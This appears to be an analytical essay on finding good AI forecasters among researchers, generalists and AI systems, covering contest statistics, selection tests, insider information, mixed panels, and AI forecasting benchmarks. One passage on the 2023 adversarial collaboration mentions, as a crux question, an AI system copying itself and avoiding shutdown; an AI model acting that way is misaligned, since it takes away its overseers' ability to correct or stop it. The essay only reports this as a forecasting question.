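A correlation of about 0.05 would arise if fast and slow years were equally common and systems reached 66% of the targets in fast years and 44% in slow ones. With enough questions, Ines would beat Tom by 0.064 in every fast year and lose to him by 0.024 in every slow one. An organiser who ran the contest in a slow year would wrongly hire Tom, and asking another thousand questions would only make the organiser more confident in that choice. If years were independent of one another, collecting the equivalent of 400 independent questions would take about 20 years.

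Nobody has measured the correlation for AI questions, and it will vary with the mix of questions. An organiser can lower it by asking comparative questions, such as which of two benchmarks will see the larger rise by June. A fast year raises scores on both benchmarks, so expecting rapid progress gives a forecaster no advantage. But such questions leave out the overall pace of progress, which is often what a government wants to know. Each year provides roughly one new observation of that pace, so a contest needs much longer to find people who can predict it than to find people who can predict which parts of AI will move first.

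### What happens to the winners

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, measured how stable forecasting skill is. For 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who worked alone, they split each person's questions into two random halves. Accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74, but the correlation from one season of the project to the next was only about 0.45.

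People may have changed how hard they worked between seasons, but we would expect some of the drop anyway if luck affected many of a season's questions in the same way. In a season with more upheaval than usual, people who tend to predict change will do well on both halves of their questions. Their scores on the two halves will then be similar for a reason that disappears the following year.

If 100 researchers compete and the organiser keeps the best 10, those 10 will typically have scored about 1.75 standard deviations above the average, around the 96th percentile. If scores have a correlation of 0.45 between years, regression toward the mean should bring the 10 down to about 0.8 standard deviations above average the next year (0.45 × 1.75), around the 79th percentile. It is quite possible that the correlation for AI is only 0.2, given how closely the questions are linked, and the 10 would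 then fall to about the 64th percentile.

Selection is still worth doing on these numbers, but the panel shouldn't be very small. A commenter on *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an analysis of Metaculus forecasts, points out the trade-off between better forecasters and more of them. With the 0.45 correlation, the top five of 100 researchers should score about 0.9 standard deviations above average the next year, and the top 20 about 0.6. Choosing 20 gives up a third of that advantage, but averaging 20 forecasts instead of five cuts the variance from any independent errors to a quarter.

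A contest that pays only the winner can select for reckless forecasters. Suppose it has ten questions, each with a true chance of 70%. An honest forecaster can't score better than 0.09, while one who says 100% every time has a 3% chance of a perfect score. In a field of 100 people, that gamble may well be the best way to win. It's safer to pay everyone for their time and add a bonus that depends on each person's own score.

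### Signals that arrive sooner

A funder who can't wait years for a track record could look for other signs of accuracy. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of them on the same project data. These are the correlations with accuracy on questions that they hadn't used to measure the sign itself, leaving out the plus and minus signs:

| Sign of a good forecaster | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- |
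| Accurate on other questions | 0.74 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Changes forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changes forecasts often | 0.32 |
| High score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| High score on a political knowledge test | 0.10 |
| Has an advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Rates own expertise highly | 0.00 |

The last two rows describe roughly how institutions choose experts. People's ratings of their own expertise were almost perfectly consistent from one set of questions to another (0.97) but were unrelated to their scores. Publication records are little better as predictors. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite one study of medical forecasts in which a measure of how much a researcher had published and been cited was unrelated to accuracy, and another in which the correlation was 0.15. Doctors who worked on a clinical trial were, if anything, slightly worse at predicting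 its result than doctors who didn't.

Closeness to the crowd is the most useful sign on the list when time is short, because it can be measured before any questions resolve. The organiser calculates a Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. If the crowd says 70%, someone who said 60% scores 0.01 and someone who said 20% scores 0.25. This works because the crowd is usually more accurate than its members, so people whose forecasts are far from it are usually wrong. In one test with 30 questions, the person in each pair who was closer to the crowd was later the more accurate one about 65% of the time.

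This measure has an obvious flaw for Arb's purpose. Researchers are worth recruiting because they may know something the crowd has missed, but the measure penalises them for disagreeing with the crowd. A researcher who had forecast a score of 40% on the MATH benchmark in 2021, when Hypermind's crowd expected 13%, would have looked like the worst forecaster in the contest, although the score turned out to be 50%. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that the measure may miss accurate people with unusual views. An organiser could use it to find researchers who guess wildly on everything, but should look at the reasoning of anyone who disagrees with the crowd on only a few technical questions.

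Frequent updating is in principle a better sign of skill, but it also depends on how much free time people have. Scoring only the forecasts that everyone makes on the same day would address this, but would measure skill somewhat less precisely. In the project's data, people's first forecasts measured skill less consistently than their last ones (0.68 against 0.83), partly because the last ones also reflected how much effort people put into keeping up.

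Nearly all this evidence comes from volunteers answering questions on politics and economics. Having an advanced degree, in any subject, is a very crude measure of expertise on questions such as whether a particular government will fall. Atanasov and Himmelstein say the evidence from other fields is thin, and call for research on whether subject knowledge matters more there. The zeros in the table are a good reason to ignore a researcher's confidence, but they don't show that knowledge of machine learning is useless for forecasting its progress.

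### Testing people in an hour

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify good forecasters with tests instead of a long contest. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,194 people took a battery of reasoning tests and forecast 36 quantities that any layperson could understand, such as economic figures. Their test results correlated at about 0.67 with their forecasting accuracy.

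Two of the quickest tests were among the most informative. One measures denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer a 9-in-100 chance to a 1-in-10 chance because nine is more than one. The other, the cognitive reflection test, uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In a smaller pilot with 170 people, a 17-minute selection of tests predicted accuracy nearly as well as the full 103-minute set, with a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.70.

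*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from a team led by Mark Himmelstein, adds real forecasting questions to the reasoning tasks. It explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). The newsletter post, which describes an earlier version of the paper, gives just over 60%, and about 40% for the reasoning tasks alone. The test takes an hour, but the organiser then has to wait a month or more for the forecasting questions to resolve. That is still much quicker than the nine months that the Good Judgment Project needed.

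The test would probably be less useful among machine-learning researchers. Many of them will already know the bat-and-ball puzzle. More importantly, nearly all of them reason well with numbers, and a test can't separate people who get similar scores. If researchers' scores on the reasoning tests vary half as much as the general sample's, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41 under the usual correction for a narrower range, and the share of variation explained would fall from 45% to 17%.

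Merkle and colleagues also found that most of their tests give more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones. Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the proficiency test, so keeping only the top quarter of candidates would have excluded a third of the superforecasters. It makes more sense to use such a test to drop the bottom quarter or so and let the rest compete.

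The pool of candidates doesn't need to be huge. The Good Judgment Project began with thousands of volunteers, but *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports finding superforecasters in a pool of only a few hundred experts, and more quickly than the original method allowed. This is encouraging for AI, where recruiting a few hundred willing researchers is realistic. But the top 2% of 300 people is only six, so an organiser with a pool that size would have to accept a larger share of it and rely more on averaging forecasts.

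### Whether general skill carries over to AI

Since AI questions are so closely linked, an organiser might prefer to test researchers on elections, prices and football, where 100 questions can provide nearly as much evidence as 100 independent ones. But this could select people who are good at forecasting those subjects and not AI.

The best figures on this come from Tetlock's political experts. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' calibration in their own specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. For discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, the correlation was 0.31. These are not much below the 0.45 correlation between forecasters' overall accuracy in one season and the next in the later tournament, although the measures differ. Short-term and long-term calibration correlated at 0.53, which gives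 some hope that researchers who do well on questions about next spring will also do well on questions about 2030.

Evidence from AI forecasting is less reassuring. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters had qualified by forecasting other subjects, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that they gave the four AI benchmark results less than half the probability that the experts did. Their general forecasting skill didn't prevent a large error on AI, the one subject where most of the surprises were in the same direction.

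General questions could still help an organiser reject researchers who are erratic or wildly overconfident. But the organiser would have to ask questions about AI to find out which of the others know something useful about it.

### Persuading researchers to take part

Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts approached in late 2024 answered its 15-minute survey. In the 2022 tournament, about half the experts who signed up dropped out. If both rates applied to a new contest, 2,000 invitations would produce 200 starters and fewer than 100 finishers. The numbers may be even lower, because a contest takes much more effort than a survey. When one group invited experts to help forecast the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, none replied.

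The contest would also be expensive if it paid researchers close to their usual rate. Sixty questions at 20 minutes each take 20 hours. At $150 an hour, an illustrative figure, that is $3,000 a person, or $300,000 for 100 people.

The risk to their reputation may deter researchers from public forecasting contests more than a lack of money does. A professor could damage an established reputation by being publicly wrong 40 times, while a hobbyist has nothing to lose and can gain a reputation by doing well. The organiser could reduce this risk by keeping names private until the contest ends and then letting people decide whether to publish their scores under their names. The public list would still need to include the anonymous results, because otherwise it could show only the successes.

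Leech and Yagudin may be right that researchers would come to like schemes that recruited them. But a scheme that attracts only people who already like forecasting is also acceptable, since those are the people Arb wanted. A funder can't, however, draw conclusions about researchers in general from the few who finish.

#### Secrets and scores

The researchers with the most valuable information work at AI companies, and many of them can't share it. Even a probability given without reasons can reveal confidential information. If an engineer raises her forecast that her employer will release a model this month from 20% to 95%, readers can infer that a release is probably coming.

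Inside information also spoils the contest as a test of judgement. Suppose five of 50 questions are about the engineer's own company and she knows the answers. If she gives them 95% and is right each time, she scores 0.0025 on each instead of a typical 0.20. This lowers her average over all 50 questions by about 0.02, which is as large as Ines's advantage over Tom. The engineer would lose this advantage as soon as she changed jobs or the questions were about another company.

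In a public contest, the cleanest solution is for employees to skip questions about their own company. Companies could also run private contests on their own launch dates and test results. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe such contests as a way for firms to plan and to find analytical talent. They note that employment rules may prevent firms from using intelligence tests. But the contest questions would resolve within weeks or months, so a firm could soon judge forecasters by their accuracy. An AI company would learn which of its staff forecast well, although it might not want to tell anyone else.

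#### Money riding on the answer

Many researchers at AI companies own shares in them, so they may benefit if the public expects rapid progress. A proper scoring rule penalises exaggerated forecasts, but the penalty can be small. Someone who believes 50% but reports 60% adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to their expected Brier score. If the contest pays a bonus that falls by $100 for each point of Brier score, that exaggeration costs them $1 on average. Exaggerating by 40 percentage points costs $16. Small bonuses therefore can't outweigh a large stake in the company, and an organiser should ask participants to declare what they own. Keeping individual forecasts private until a question closes would also help, since an exaggeration that nobody sees can't raise a share price.

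Some researchers can affect the outcomes they forecast. For example, a person who decides when a company publishes its benchmark results can make a forecast about them come true by delaying publication by a week.

Prediction markets make both problems worse because people can bet much larger sums. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a model by the end of the month, and it trades at 30 cents. An employee who knows the release is on Thursday can buy 10,000 contracts and make $7,000, at the expense of people who relied on public information. The employee's trades push the price towards the truth, so anyone who only reads the price benefits. But a trader who is likely to lose to insiders has good reason to leave, and the market loses people who might have forecast the questions insiders know nothing about.

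A funder looking for talent should be especially wary of market profits. A trader who made a lot of money betting on three release dates may have excellent judgement or inside information from the release team, and the trading record looks the same in either case. Even without AI insiders, earnings were also a less stable sign of skill in the Good Judgment Project. Traders' rankings had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.18 from one season to the next, compared with 0.37 and 0.44 for people who stated probabilities.

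### Training researchers or teaching generalists

Two infectious-disease researchers, one of whom also worked for Metaculus, argued in 2022 that funders were spending too much on generalists and too little on teaching experts to forecast. They expected an expert to beat a generalist with the same forecasting aptitude and training on questions in the expert's field, especially when events move quickly and nobody has time to study the subject.

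Generalists' first forecasts of the 2022 monkeypox outbreak were far too low because they overlooked cases in countries where the disease was already established. Later they overestimated how fast the outbreak was growing because they didn't allow for doctors getting better at detecting the disease. Elicitation is a close equivalent in AI, since better testing can raise scores even when the models haven't improved.

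Their other argument, which holds even if experts aren't more accurate, is that most forecasts that affect decisions are informal guesses made in committees, often using confidential information and without outside forecasters present. A safety team deciding whether a model needs another month of testing is forecasting what the model will do. Training the team to forecast could improve that decision, while hiring a panel of generalists would require showing them the model first.

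The two researchers acknowledge knowing of no direct evidence for their claims about accuracy, and both stood to gain if funders accepted the proposal. They also discuss earthquake forecasting, which is a good counterexample. Someone who knows how often earthquakes of each size have happened can forecast them reasonably well without understanding plate tectonics, and a geologist's deeper understanding doesn't automatically produce a better forecast.

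The choice depends largely on which kind of knowledge is easier to teach. Probability training is short and seems to help. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study in which forecasters who completed an optional course were more accurate (a correlation of 0.21), mostly because of the course and partly because better forecasters chose to take it. Katsagounos and colleagues report that training in structured analogies also improved forecasts. In this method, people list similar past cases, rate how similar each is, and base their forecast on how those cases turned out. But a reanalysis of a four-year geopolitical tournament, using a score designed to measure foresight, suggests that training and teamwork may not have improved foresight.

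Teaching machine learning to a generalist takes much longer than teaching a researcher to forecast, though 200 hours of reading may be enough for questions about benchmarks. The generalist can also use that reading on hundreds of questions, while a trained researcher may answer 20 and return to work. Training researchers makes more sense for questions that depend on unwritten knowledge or on decisions made inside companies. For public benchmarks with a long record, paying a few dozen generalists to study is probably the better investment.

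Nobody has run an experiment in which half of a group of researchers are trained in forecasting, half of a group of generalists are paid to study AI, and everyone answers the same questions. Without one, if trained researchers forecast well, the reason could be the training, their knowledge of AI, or the sort of person who volunteers.

### Is the bar low?

Leech and Yagudin suggested that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly were enough to match the best forecasters. They gave this a 33% chance, and note in a footnote that the exact number depends on what counts as low and on how good Hypermind's trained forecasters were. If they are right, finding good forecasters among researchers mainly means recruiting willing people and giving them a short course.

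Their main evidence is the disease project, in which health professionals came within 3% of experienced forecasters. That difference is too small to show which group was better, but it doesn't show that they were equal either. The difference between two crowds' average forecasts varies less from question to question than the difference between two individuals' forecasts. But even if its standard deviation were only 0.05, detecting a gap of 0.007 would take about 200 independent questions, and the project had 61.

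*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* provides newer support, reporting that the top 20% of people who took the test forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. If one in five can match a group that the Good Judgment Project chose as its top 2%, that level of accuracy is more common than the name "superforecaster" suggests. Machine-learning researchers should be well represented in that fifth, since the test rewards reasoning about probability. However, the result comes from a fairly short set of everyday questions, which may have given the very best forecasters little opportunity to outperform the others.

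Leech and Yagudin's footnote also gives some evidence that top forecasters vary in skill. In a tournament run by CSET, a think tank, Yagudin's team had a relative Brier score four times as good as that of a team of official "top forecasters". Relative scores measure the distance from the crowd's score, so four times as good could mean beating the crowd by 0.04 instead of 0.01. Still, if people with the same title differ this much, it may be fairly easy to become a top forecaster but much harder to match the best of them.

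The easier version is enough for Arb's proposal, because a panel of 20 researchers who understand machine learning and each forecast as well as an ordinary superforecaster would be very useful. Given the evidence, the probability that willing, trained researchers can reach that level on everyday questions is above 33%. Their technical knowledge may not give them an advantage in forecasting AI, since experts with plenty of it did no better than a coin toss at predicting which methods would work.

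### A procedure for one year

A funder could try the following, with costs and drop-out rates as assumed above.

1. Invite 2,000 researchers who have recently published at major machine-learning conferences or who work at AI companies. Expect about 200 to accept. Ask each to declare their employer and any shares in AI companies.
2. Give everyone the one-hour proficiency test and a short course in probability. Drop the bottom quarter once the test's forecasting questions have resolved.
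3. For the next five months, ask those who remain 60 questions, half of them about AI and half about other subjects. Everyone answers on the same day, and nobody answers questions about their own employer. Have 20 superforecasters answer too.
4. Choose the 20 best researchers by a rule fixed in advance, and record the list before asking anything else. Pick another 20 at random from the rest as a comparison.
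5. In the last five months, ask both groups and the superforecasters 100 new questions about AI, at least half of them comparative. Compare the average forecasts of groups of equal size.

The last step needs new questions because the chosen researchers' earlier scores include the luck that got them chosen.

Suppose the differences between two groups' scores on a question have a standard deviation of 0.1, half the figure for Ines and Tom, because averaging removes some of each person's noise. With a correlation of 0.05 between questions, the smallest gap detectable with 100 questions is about 0.05. If the comparative questions lowered the correlation to 0.01, the smallest detectable gap would be about 0.03. For groups scoring around 0.20, these gaps are roughly 25% and 15% of the score.

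A year would therefore be long enough to discover whether carefully chosen researchers are far better or far worse than superforecasters at AI questions. It would be too short to detect a 3% difference like the one in the disease project, and doubling the number of questions would barely help. A funder who wanted to detect smaller differences would need the same people to forecast for several years, ideally including at least one in which AI progressed more slowly than most of them expected.

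## Mixed panels and AI forecasters

A funder could run a year-long contest and still not know whether researchers or generalists forecast AI better. The funder could ask both and combine their answers. A third option now is to use AI systems, which have come close to the best human forecasters on general questions and cost only a few dollars per answer.

### When mixing helps

Adding a second group can improve a panel even if that group is less accurate. Let s1 be the square root of the better group's Brier score and s2 the square root of the worse group's. Let r measure how closely their errors (stated probability minus outcome) go together, with 1 meaning that one group's errors are always the same multiple of the other's. The average of the two forecasts then has a Brier score of

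(s1² + s2² + 2·r·s1·s2) / 4.

If the funder can weight the groups unequally, giving the worse group some weight improves the panel whenever r is below s1/s2. For groups that score 0.16 and 0.25, the limit is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

When both groups miss in the same direction, r is close to 1 and mixing does little good. In the 2022 tournament, for example, both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI benchmark results. Their r was above 0.99, over the limit of 0.84, so adding the superforecasters to the experts at any weight would have made the score worse. An equal mix would have scored 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. But nobody could have known in 2022 which group to prefer, so a mix would still have protected a funder from choosing the worse one.

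### Months of argument

A mixed panel could do better than a simple average of its members' forecasts if the members learned from each other. The 2022 tournament encouraged this by paying participants for persuading others, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few of them changed their minds, even among the most active.

Several participants later offered explanations. One doubted that written comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to arrange calls. Another never got to know their team of about a dozen people, most of whom had anonymous usernames. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

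A smaller project in April and May 2023 removed some of these obstacles. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 22 people with very different views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

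Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the concerned group's change had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

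The groups hadn't simply misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also agreed about more than their headline forecasts suggest:

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI beats people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several terrible outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
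| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Both groups therefore expected extremely capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought people would remain in charge for centuries longer. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four issues: when AI will far exceed people in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. Machine-learning researchers have relevant knowledge about the first two but no obvious advantage on the other two.

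#### Why near-term evidence would settle so little

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should reduce the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 (about 5%).

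A crux can narrow the gap between two people's forecasts, on average, only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and Bob gives it 1%. If METR finds dangerous abilities, Alice will move to 30% and Bob to 3%. If it doesn't, Alice will move to 10% and Bob to 0.5%. These numbers are consistent only if Alice gives the finding a 50% chance and Bob gives it 20%. The gap, now 19 points, will grow to 27 if METR finds the abilities and shrink to 9.5 if it doesn't. If the true chance of the finding is 35%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 15.6 points. But if Alice and Bob had agreed on the chance of the finding and been right, the expected gap would equal the current one, because each person's current forecast is the average of their two possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each is.

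According to a comment on the Institute's announcement of the 2022 results, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. This agreement helps explain why forecasts of AI capabilities were weak cruxes. People who expect similar progress by 2030 can't settle their dispute about extinction risk by waiting to see that progress. Adding better technical forecasters to a panel may therefore improve its forecasts for 2030 without bringing its members closer to agreement on extinction risk.

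Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants because they disagreed with each other, so their project shows how hard it is to reconcile opposing camps, not how an ordinary panel would behave. Two of the sceptics were domain experts, so the split wasn't purely between professions. On the Institute's later monthly panel, superforecasters did move towards the experts' view of AI's importance.

When the groups remain this far apart, a combined forecast depends mostly on how the organiser combines their answers. The simple average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7%. A funder would learn more from both groups' forecasts than from either combined figure.

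### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The best-known comparison of AI forecasters with superforecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions are about data series, such as share prices, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

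In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

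The difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, and the differences for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it. The Institute acknowledges this uncertainty and that its human figures are from 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects mainly to that old baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally forecast in teams and revise often. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with published code, adds that 39 of them forecast once, on 21 July 2024. The AI systems have answered later questions, so the two groups have never forecast the same market questions. The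 Institute therefore has to adjust their scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

#### Forecasting with the market price in view

Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market's price when they answer a question from that market. Good Judgment points out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, so the model may have done little more than copy them. But Dominus found that the superforecasters saw prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

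Forecasters can be tested against the market price. Dominus checked 527 sets of forecasts, nearly all from AI systems, and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest to a significant improvement. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's on their questions, and Cassi's was 0.022 better on its questions.

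ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. More elaborate systems may do much better without a price, but we can't tell from a test that supplies one. This matters for AI forecasting because many of the questions that funders care about have no active market. Where a market does exist, a system that relies on its price also relies on the traders' judgement.

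### Contests against professionals

Metaculus has run contests comparing AI and human forecasters on the same live questions. This avoids a problem with many earlier claims of parity, which relied on questions that had already resolved. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that information about the answers can leak into such tests.

For Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records answered the same 99 questions as AI systems ("bots"). Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't help a bot qualify. It hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half.

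Metaculus then combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the results. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the professionals gave the event a higher probability. The last column of this table translates the bots' average score into the probability they would have given to an event that the professionals put at 70%:

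| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team's true lead could have been about 6 points. Good Judgment cites Metaculus as reporting that professionals lead "by a large margin", which was true up to mid-2025 but not in either 2026 contest.

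According to Wilson, four of the ten individual professionals still beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in the spring. These individual rankings are less reliable than the team scores, because luck is more likely to change the order when many individuals are compared.

The contests also show that a larger panel isn't always better. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals in the summer, far worse than the top ten. In the spring, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2, but adding more bots eventually made the score worse. Weak bots probably added errors that the better ones didn't have, and the median weighted all bots equally. An organiser who invited every willing researcher onto a panel could have the same problem.

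AI systems have also beaten human volunteers in open competition. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning system's developer spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest lasted only four months.

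### How well AI systems forecast AI

These results cover many subjects, and high accuracy overall could hide poor accuracy on AI. Metaculus included AI among its categories in the spring but gave no separate scores for it. Two of its sample questions were whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May. A system could answer both well without understanding how fast models improve.

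Astral Codex Ten reports, after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, that leading human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. It cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous math problems, by the end of the year. One miss is weak evidence, and even many misses could come from a single underestimate of the pace of progress. The article is informal and gives no scores, so it can't show whether AI systems forecast these questions better or worse than researchers do.

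AI systems are likely to share the generalists' errors. Metaculus's prompt for its own bots says that good forecasters favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible advice for Metaculus's questions, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved as No. But it would have made a forecaster even more likely to miss the jump in mathematics scores in 2022.

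Changing the prompt may not solve this. Staff at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that when they asked a system to assume AI would advance quickly, it gave higher numbers on every AI question without really working out the consequences. About a year earlier, systems had also done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect the economy if a government adopted it. A funder deciding whether to pay for a safety programme needs conditional forecasts of this kind.

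### Whom to recruit when forecasting is cheap

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, a funder would start with the AI system's forecast and ask who could improve it. The formula for mixed panels implies that the best person to add may be someone who is less accurate than the AI system but makes different errors.

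Suppose the AI system has a Brier score of 0.16, and that the funder averages its forecasts equally with one person's:

| Person added | Person's own score | r with the AI system | Score of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecaster who reads the same news | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.156 |
| Researcher with unpublished information | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.144 |
| Researcher who relies on published papers | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.170 |

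These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why cheap forecasting helps only one part of Arb's case. The first researcher improves the forecast more than the superforecaster does, while the second makes it worse. If AI systems can read every public paper, being well read is no longer a good reason to hire a researcher. Trained models have already outdone experts at predicting which of two research methods will work. Technical knowledge will remain valuable when it is unwritten, or when someone needs it to notice that an AI system has misread a result.

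AI systems also take over much of the generalist's research. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes an agent that read election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, a language model can do research that would take him a week. He now thinks intuitive judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time to do. He also lists the models' faults that a person might catch, including overconfidence, misused probabilities and missed connections.

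Dismissing generalists is still risky, because someone has to check the AI systems' work and some professional forecasters still beat every bot. People may also have an edge on questions that span years. A forecaster at Mantic, which builds AI forecasters, told the Hindustan Times that they still do, though competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

#### Facts and questions

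A researcher can share unpublished information and leave the forecasting to another person or an AI system. Suppose an engineer is free to say that a laboratory is preparing to train a much larger model on mathematics problems. A funder could pay her for half an hour, about $75 at the rate assumed earlier, and give that fact to an AI system that forecasts 50 related questions. Paying her to answer all 50 herself would cost far more. Confidentiality would often prevent such sharing, but a company could use this approach internally with its own staff and data.

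Writing questions may also become a larger part of the work. An AI system can answer thousands of questions, but even precise answers are useless if the questions are badly written. In the spring contest, Metaculus canceled 30 of its 327 questions, or about 9%. Questions about AI are especially hard to write because benchmarks contain errors and companies change how they test their models. A researcher could identify a test that will still be informative in two years, and an experienced forecaster could write a rule for judging the result that leaves little room for argument. Choosing the right subject is even harder, as the search for cruxes showed.

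#### Testing recruits against an AI system

AI assistance makes it harder to judge a forecaster's own ability. Metaculus cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. In a contest to find good forecasters among researchers, someone who copied a strong AI system's forecasts could win without adding anything of their own.

An organiser could show every entrant the same AI forecast and score only the improvement. If the AI forecast is 60% and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.16. A researcher who moves to 75% scores 0.0625 and gets credit for the difference, 0.0975. One who stays at 60% gets no credit, and one who moves to 40% loses 0.20. The method still needs many questions. Superforecasters should take the same test, since a funder needs to know whether they also improve on the AI forecast.
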